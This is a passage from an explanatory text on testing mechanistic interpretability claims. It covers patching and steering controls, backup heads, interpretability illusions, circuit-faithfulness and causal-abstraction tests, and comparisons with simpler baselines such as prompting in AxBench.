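| Replacement | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple, with no other data needed | Zero may be far from any value the component normally has |
| Average over a dataset | Keeps the component's typical level | The average itself may never occur |
| Value from another prompt | The component really produces this value | Results vary with the prompt, so the test needs many of them |

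Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9.9 and 10.1. Later layers may depend on it as a constant, so setting it to zero could ruin the output even though the neuron carries almost no information about the prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt would barely change the output. Both results are correct, but only the replacement tests whether differences in the neuron's value affect the answer.

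Heimersheim and Nanda usually recommend patching from a matched prompt, because it controls for everything the two prompts share and tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. But using a matched prompt limits what the test can show, since a component can be essential to every prompt and still have no effect when patched this way.

### Controls for steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of copying one from another run:

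new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The direction has length 1, so the strength is the size of the change. Suppose that the makers of the invented entropy score find a direction that they call "uncertainty". Adding it makes the model say "I'm not sure" more often. Before they credit the direction, they need to know what else would have had that effect. Here are some made-up results:

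| Strength | Hedging with the "uncertainty" direction | Hedging with a random direction | Correct arithmetic with the "uncertainty" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 8% | 21% | 89% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 55% | 22% | 88% |
| 8 | 80% | 48% | 41% |

The random direction has the same length and is added to the same layer at the same strength. It does little at −4 and 4, so those results support an effect specific to the tested direction. At 8, the random direction also makes the model hedge, and the model's arithmetic gets much worse, so much of the rise to 80% may come from general damage to the model. Reporting only the largest effect would therefore leave out the stronger evidence at −4 and 4.

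Testing several strengths produces a dose-response curve. A graded effect that reverses with the sign of the vector is harder to explain as general damage than a single jump at one strength. The curve needn't be straight, since the hedging rate can't rise above 100%, but it should show the range in which the effect is specific. Testing the model on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, shows what else the vector changes. For example, when Brunello and colleagues inserted an "8", the change also produced an extra 3.

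A random direction is a fairly weak comparison, because most random directions probably matter little to later layers. A tougher test uses a direction for an unrelated concept, scaled to the same length. If the makers found their direction by searching for one that changes the output, they should also run the same search on a randomised version of the component. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) did this by replacing the weights of a feed-forward block in GPT-2 small with random matrices. The search then found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained block, which a comparison with a single random direction would not have revealed.

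The makers should also test the direction on prompts they didn't use to find it, preferably with different wording. Makelov and colleagues changed the names, objects, places and sentence templates for their tests on GPT-2 small. They found that a search trained on only a few names could easily overfit.

### When another part takes over

These controls guard against false positives, but a test can also miss a component that matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model by calculating how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and by replacing the layer's output with its values on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, replacement had a smaller effect than the direct contribution. They had expected a larger one, since replacement removes the direct contribution and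 may also disrupt later layers.

McGrath and colleagues attribute this to another layer partly compensating for the one removed. In their first examples, removing one attention layer's contribution made a later one, layer 20, add more to the answer. Other attention layers hardly changed. Some feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less, which also partly offset the removal. McGrath and colleagues describe these examples as largely anecdotal, and in their larger follow-up analysis, compensation is only partial on average.

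The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious reason for the model to develop backups, so the result is more surprising without it.

A backup head can hide most of the effect of removing another head. Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit difference, raising it from −1 to 3, while head B adds nothing. If a researcher removes A and B makes up 70% of the loss, B adds 2.8 and the difference falls only to 1.8. The measured effect of A is then 1.2, although A normally adds 4. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues and point out that the remaining 30% is often large enough to detect.

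If B compensated perfectly for the loss of A, removing A alone would have no visible effect. Researchers would have to restore A in a corrupted run or remove A and B together to detect A's role. They can also hold the later components at their clean values while removing A, so that B can't react. This isolates A's direct contribution, but the later components in that run no longer respond to earlier ones.

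### A patch that opens an unused path

Makelov and colleagues found the opposite problem. A patch can change the answer as expected through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They patched single directions, leaving the rest of each activation vector as it was, and showed how this can go wrong in a network that copies its input x to its output:

hidden neurons = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron

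The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third varies with the input and produces the output. If the input is 1 and we patch in the third neuron's value from an input of 5, the output becomes 5, as it should.

Patching along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons also gives 5. The two inputs differ in that direction only because of the first neuron, but the patch spreads the change over both neurons. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The third neuron still carries the original input, but anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the patched direction stores x.

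The same thing can happen in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. The block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues searched these activations for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the Mary and John sentences. They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, and ran the same test on a direction in the residual stream.

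| Patch | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The block's whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

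A fall of 100% removes the preference for the correct name, and a larger one reverses it. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Patching the block's whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues call this pattern an interpretability illusion. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after its "ignored" part was removed, although "ignored" there means only that the three name movers ignore that part, and other heads may use it.

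Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They applied the test to the small network's third neuron, which actually determines the output. When they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject a good direction.

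That figure depends on the length of the vector. Patching a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the part that Wu and colleagues kept is about 0.45 long. When it is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives the full 5, although they say that rescaling would make the problem worse. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output of this small network depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. So the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here, which still supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a rotation like that would have to mix the block's activations with the residual stream.

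Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 evidence partly because of the metric. They regard 4.2% changed answers as a failure to find anything, and note that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference could mean that a probability moved from 0.505 to 0.5025. Such small shifts can't fully explain the result here, because the average logit difference in the name task was about 3.5, which made the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. Losing nearly half of that difference is a large effect for a single block, even if the answer rarely changes.

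They also object that, in the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force the model to give the other answer. The objection is sound for that experiment but doesn't apply to the name task, which used held-out sentences.

The remaining disagreement is about what to call the extra path. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block might contain two signals that normally cancel until the patch separates them, but they doubt that so many blocks would contain such pairs. On either view, a successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the direction carries the signal in an ordinary run. Patching the whole component and removing the ignored part are easy ways to check whether it does.

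### States that the model never reaches

No input makes the small network produce the hidden values (3, 2, 1), because its second neuron is always 0. Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2. The feed-forward block's output barely distinguished the two name orders before their patch, but afterwards it separated them strongly and in the opposite direction.

Even an activation copied from a real run can create an unfamiliar combination. If a patch puts information about the Eiffel Tower into one layer of a run about the Colosseum, each part is normal by itself, but later layers may receive signals about both landmarks. Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. If they normally range from −2 to 3 along a direction, adding 10 moves them to between 8 and 13. The result shows how the model behaves in that unusual state, which may be useful to know, but it's weak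 evidence about ordinary prompts. Researchers can at least report the normal range and check whether the effect already appears inside it.

One proposed remedy is to train the model on the interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that learns by reconstructing text in which a special mask has replaced some of the tokens. A researcher can test how much a word matters by masking it, and the model has already seen many such masks in training. Madsen and colleagues say that this makes removing input features normal for the model "by construction".

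The argument is reasonable for masked words, but it doesn't automatically extend to the model's other controls, which let users strengthen or weaken a labelled concept. Training on masked text doesn't teach a model how to handle a concept at ten times its usual strength. The claim also comes from the model's developer. And because the remedy requires training a new model, it can't fix experiments on existing ones.

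### Where a fact can be edited

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, alters the output matrix W of one feed-forward block:

new W = W + abᵀ

For an activation x, this adds (b · x)a to the block's output. ROME sets b so that b · x is large when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and small otherwise, and sets a so that the model then answers "Rome". If tracing finds where the model stores the fact, the layers with the highest tracing scores should be the best ones to edit.

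In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict where editing would work best. Edits succeeded even in layers where tracing suggested the fact wasn't stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction, then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the block's output. Every score then fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. The edits seem to rely on the same kind of unused path as the misleading patches. Such a path may exist in many layers, whether or not they hold the fact.

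Causal tracing may still point to the right layers despite Hase and colleagues' result, because a model could recall a fact in one layer and accept an override in another. But Zhang and Nanda found that the tracing peak was much weaker with swapped subjects, which is a separate reason for caution. Whether or not tracing points to the right layers, a successful edit can't confirm the fact's location. Makelov and colleagues also cite research in which editing one fact often failed to change facts that logically depend on it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit rewrote the model's knowledge.

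The "uncertainty" direction has the same weakness. Opening a window reliably cools a heated room, and opening it wider cools the room more, but this doesn't show how the thermostat works. If the direction passed every control, its makers would have a vector that makes this model hedge more often on prompts like those they tested, which would be useful for steering it. To call the direction the model's uncertainty, they would also need to show that activations along it rise without intervention when the model's answers vary more, and that cancelling this rise makes the model hedge less.

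## Test an explanation of a whole mechanism

A direction that makes a model hedge is at best one part of a mechanism. To explain the behaviour, researchers must find every part it depends on, say what each part does, and show that together the parts are enough to produce it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to do this for the name task in GPT-2 small, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

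The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56. A simple algorithm could find the right name by listing the names, dropping any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does roughly this with 26 attention heads in seven groups. The three main groups are duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and register where that name appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the name movers away from "John" and towards the name to copy.

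Two more groups help to detect the repeated name, and another lowers the score of the correct name. The researchers found the last group unexpectedly, when they ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the name movers' role. They call the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers".

Researchers found the circuit by using path patching to work backwards from the logits. Their explanation covers only attention. They left the feed-forward blocks in place, and the model can't do the task if all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer are removed.

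### Circuit faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues let its heads work normally and replaced the output of every other head with an average. They took the averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These averages keep the grammar but contain no information about which name is repeated. F(C) is the average logit difference when circuit C is tested this way, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model.

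Circuit faithfulness is the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score, had a gap of only about 0.1, so it would rank higher on circuit faithfulness alone. A circuit with only one of two interchangeable pathways would also score well.

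Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Removing a set of components K should affect the circuit and the model equally. The crude circuit fails this test when K is the set of name movers, because the full model still has backup name movers and the circuit doesn't.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups, and sets built by a search that added one head at a time to maximize the gap. The full circuit did well on the random sets and the groups, but the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

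Minimality requires every head to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K that makes this difference large:

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

The test needs the set K because a backup head may matter only after the heads it replaces are removed. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, but that is a low threshold, especially as the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

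Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence about Mary's day just before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The result is good evidence for the algorithm but little evidence about which heads carry it out.

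### Six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar ideas into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outscore the other on about half of the inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score still depends on the full model's score for the same input. If it does, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. The minimality test adds random connections to the circuit and checks whether removing one of the circuit's original connections does more damage than removing most of the random ones.

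They tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers that engineers had compiled from ordinary programs, so the true mechanism was known. One of the others completes repeated text. For example, it continues "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Another predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

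| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail, though most people would call it an excellent approximation. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a flawed circuit.

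The name-task circuit passed its discoverers' minimality test, which covered attention heads, but failed when Shi and colleagues tested the connections between heads. They could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

However, neither circuit is an arbitrary selection, since both matched the model significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues also found a problem with judging a circuit by how much damage removing it does. When they ablated components by substituting values from another prompt, ablating the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than ablating the circuit alone.

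### Rerunning the search for a circuit

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. Patching every connection separately takes too many runs in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, which measures how quickly the output score changes as the activation changes:

estimated effect ≈ (change in the activation between two prompts) × (gradient of the output score)

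A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which helps when the output doesn't change linearly. The program then averages the estimates over a dataset and keeps the most important connections.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the resulting circuit depends on the data and the settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: names, greater-than, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

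overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits with 20 connections each, 15 of them shared, have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6.

To imitate collecting a new dataset, the researchers drew prompts at random from the original one, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They did this 100 times and reran the search each time. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated new prompts of the same kind and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

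Changes in settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found 28 connections and another found 10, with only three in common. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so that score gives no reason to prefer either. On the name task, the circuits from all seven versions tested disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The low overlap between these circuits shows that the searches were unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model has several good explanations.

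Part of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With EAP, it often exceeded the average. But when a connection's standard deviation is half its average effect, 100 prompts are enough to estimate that average to within about 5%. Much of the instability probably arises at the cut-off, where many connections have similar scores and a small change determines which ones are included.

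The overlap measure also gives trivial and vital connections equal weight, so circuits could share a stable core and still look very different. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

A better search would not help if the score that guides it rewarded the wrong circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for cases where this happens. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would normally keep more of the model's behaviour. Each circuit received two scores:

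- Circuit faithfulness, from how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
- Behaviour, from how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. For the greater-than task, they counted correct answers instead.

They call a pair misranked when the circuit with the better circuit-faithfulness score has the worse behaviour score.

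They first made the circuits themselves, by swapping some connections in a known circuit for others. Misranking occurred even there, so a faulty search can't be the only cause. They then compared circuits from four automatic methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, including the name and greater-than tasks. To score a circuit, they had to replace the signals outside it, either with activations from another prompt or with zeros. (They also tried averages.)

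| Search method | Misranked, other prompt | Average behaviour lost | Misranked, zeros | Average behaviour lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% | 4.07 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% | 1.44 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% | 1.40 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% | 11.75 points |

ACDC removes connections one at a time if patching them makes little difference, and Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. When activations from another prompt replaced the originals, the scores misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs, but the average loss from choosing the worse circuit was below two percentage points. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so sampling noise may explain some of these reversals. Noise is a less likely explanation for Edge-SP's loss of nearly 12 points when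 zeros replaced the activations.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, but during the test they receive replacements, and a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate those replacements. To check this, the researchers selected 100 pairs whose misranking persisted on new prompts and meant a loss of at least half a point of behaviour. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their normal values, which reversed the ranking in 96 of the pairs.

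The search for signals to restore was lenient. It tried up to 50 random selections per pair and counted a single success, although the same selection had to work on both sets of prompts. We can't judge the figure of 96 without knowing how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. The cases were also not a random sample, so the result doesn't show that 96% of all misrankings have this cause.

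A deeper problem with the yardstick is that the behaviour score also comes from a circuit whose outside signals the researchers replaced, in this case with activations from other prompts. It doesn't measure the circuit at work in an undisturbed model. In the first column of the table, both scores use the same kind of replacement, so a misranking there partly reflects two different ways of comparing outputs. A circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall but still give a different top answer more often. Geng and colleagues accept that their behaviour score can't establish which circuit contains the real mechanism.

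### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, the one in the TIME article, builds circuits from features instead of heads. Two 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe it. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing those blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose features people can try to label.

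Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add error terms for each prompt, equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real blocks' output. They also copy the attention weights from the real run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error terms force this match, so it is no evidence that the features are right.

An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Error terms appear as unexplained contributions. The graph also can't show why a head attended to one word and not another, because the attention weights are copied.

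A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it by changing features in the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step. The experiment has the usual limits of steering, and it tests only one step of the graph.

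The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can contain the right parts while the researchers are wrong about what the parts compute. Causal scrubbing tests both claims together. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis amounts to a statement about which activations someone can swap for others without changing the model's behaviour. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, apply this to the information at every part of a model and the way the parts combine it. The procedure goes like this:

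1. Write down which parts matter and what information each one carries.
2. Choose a prompt. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, replace its activation with one from a random prompt.
3. If a part supposedly carries one piece of information, replace its activation with one from a random prompt that agrees on that piece.
4. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into each part, back to the start of the model.
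5. Repeat this for many prompts and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

If the duplicate-token heads in the name task carry only the position of the first "John", their activations from a sentence about Anna and Tom should work just as well, provided the repeated name is in the same place. Wang and colleagues ran a test much like this on the duplicate-token heads and a group of heads that helps them. Activations from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while activations that indicated a different position had at least 88% of it.

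Researchers can score the whole hypothesis by the share of the loss it recovers, where loss measures how bad the model's predictions are:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

The baseline pairs the model's predictions with randomly chosen answers. If the loss is 6 for the baseline, 3 after scrubbing and 2 for the intact model, the hypothesis recovers (6 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 75%, of the difference in loss between the baseline and the intact model.

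A vague hypothesis can score very well. Someone who claims that every detail of every activation matters never has to replace anything, so their hypothesis scores 100%. The score is useful only when the hypothesis is specific enough that a lot can be replaced.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for finding understandable algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model.

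Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a simple algorithm for the name task. Its only internal variable records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two that the sentence introduces. The algorithm then outputs the other name. One test, called an interchange intervention, goes as follows:

1. Take a base prompt, "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The second name is repeated, so the answer is "Mary".
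2. Take a source prompt in which the first name is repeated, "Anna and Tom went to the store. Anna gave a drink to".
3. Run the algorithm on the base prompt, but set its variable to the source's value, "first". The answer becomes "John".
4. Run the network on the base prompt, but replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds this variable with the same part from the source run.
5. Check whether the network also answers "John".

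Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's:

accuracy = matching answers / interventions tried

If 170 of 200 answers match, the accuracy is 0.85, but this also needs a baseline. If half of the source prompts have the same value of the variable as the base prompt, the right answer changes in only half of the tests. A swap with no effect would then score about 0.5 for a network that does the task well.

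Researchers also have to say which part of the activations holds the variable. It might be a few neurons, but it could be spread over many. An alignment map converts the activation vector into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. After swapping those numbers, researchers convert the list back:

new activation = map⁻¹(mapped base activation, with some numbers taken from the mapped source activation)

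The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a map that only rotates or reflects the activation space, so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Makelov and colleagues used this kind of search in their disputed patching experiments. The search finds a location for an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong proposals may miss the structure that is there.

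### One small network, thousands of explanations

A perfect score would prove an explanation correct only if no rival explanation could also get one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it could check for each of the two combinations that make XOR 1.

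They first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed which readings of its neurons as logical steps, such as AND and OR, fitted the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They then worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network, and tested two algorithms for XOR. Both achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and the two fitted the network in a total of 159 different ways.

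The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because some of the 85 circuits probably differ only in connections that do nothing, which a minimality test would remove. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. When they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

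These networks are tiny and don't resemble transformers. A language model does far more with its neurons, so it may allow fewer explanations for each behaviour. But nobody can count the possible explanations in a large model, and Méloux and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who says the problem disappears with scale.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

The XOR result concerns perfect scores for correct algorithms on a trained network, but Sutter and colleagues proved something more general about alignment maps. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input and that, at every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would produce it. The proof also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one and that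 the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

The proof relies on the fact that a sufficiently flexible map can work as a lookup table if every prompt leaves a different vector at a layer. For each pair of base and source prompts, the map can send the swapped list of numbers to a vector that produces the required answer. The map can therefore supply the algorithm's answers even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm.

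The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of small reversible neural networks. On the name task, these reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples for Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because they can't do the task, so here the experiment goes further than the proof. In another experiment, the maps could not get one algorithm above about 50% accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues think those maps were too small.

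A finding can also disappear when the maps are more flexible. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the results no longer suggested a location.

Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes, which could learn meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. Interventions don't remove the problem, because a powerful map can supply the structure it is supposed to find.

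### Choosing among explanations

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps came close to a perfect fit on the name task only after the 410-million-weight model had finished training. A high score from a linear map is informative if the same kind of map scores low on a random network. But the restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and there is good evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. If a linear map fails, either the proposed algorithm or this assumption could be wrong. Reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, on both trained and random networks, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the map.

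Researchers can also report a range of circuits instead of a single one. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating the 100 circuits from 100 resampled datasets as a rough distribution over possible circuits. A connection that appears in 95 of them deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40. But the distribution covers only the variation that the researchers tried. If they used EAP-IG every time, all 100 circuits could share its errors.

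Researchers can instead judge explanations by their predictions and give up on finding the only correct one. The XOR study compares this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same experimental predictions. Wu and colleagues defended their search method against Makelov and colleagues partly on the grounds that its results let people predict and control the model.

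How far this works depends on what someone needs to predict. All 85 XOR circuits give the right answer for every input, so any of them will do for predicting the output. But if we read each circuit as a list of the connections the network needs, the circuits give different predictions about what happens when an engineer cuts a connection. The engineer can cut it and check, and most of the 85 may turn out to be wrong.

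## Compare the tool with simpler methods and known answers

An interpretability tool may pass every test of chance, labels and interventions and still add nothing that a simpler method wouldn't provide. Engineers often get what they need from a model without explaining it, by cutting a connection to see what breaks, asking the model a question, or reading its answers. To find out what the tool adds, researchers have to run the simpler method, or baseline, on the same task.

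Suppose someone now proposes using the invented entropy score to flag wrong answers. Every method in this made-up table also flags 10% of the right answers as wrong.

| Method | Wrong answers caught | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens entropy at layer 20 | 60% | Activations |
| Entropy of the model's final probabilities | 59% | Output probabilities |
| Asking the model how sure it is | 45% | One more question |
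| Asking five times and comparing the answers | 68% | Five times the computation |
| Linear probe at layer 20 | 72% | Activations and labelled examples |

Reporting only the 60% would be accurate, but it would hide that the score beats the numbers the model already outputs by just one point. Looking inside at layer 20 therefore added almost nothing. The score could still be useful if it catches mistakes that the other methods miss. To check, researchers can test whether the score and the probe together catch more mistakes than the probe alone.

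### What makes a comparison fair

A weak baseline makes any tool look good, so the details matter:

- Every method gets the same task and the same test examples, and nobody drops the examples on which the tool does badly.
- Every method gets similar tuning. If the makers try 50 settings of their own tool and one setting of the baseline, luck alone will favour the tool. They should pick settings on one set of examples and report results on another.
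- Every method gets the same access and the same labelled data, or the makers say what the difference is. A probe needs labelled examples and an SAE doesn't, which is a real advantage of SAEs when nobody has labels.
- The baselines include what people would otherwise do, such as writing a prompt or reading the outputs.

### AxBench and the strength of prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two jobs: detecting a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a text and steering a model to write about it. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE units for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 for each of four layers. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The detection test added harder cases, in which a related word appears in a different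 sense.

For steering, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction and bring in the concept as well. A language model graded each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single 0 makes the score 0, so a model that can only produce incoherent text about bridges gets no credit. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

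| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
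| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

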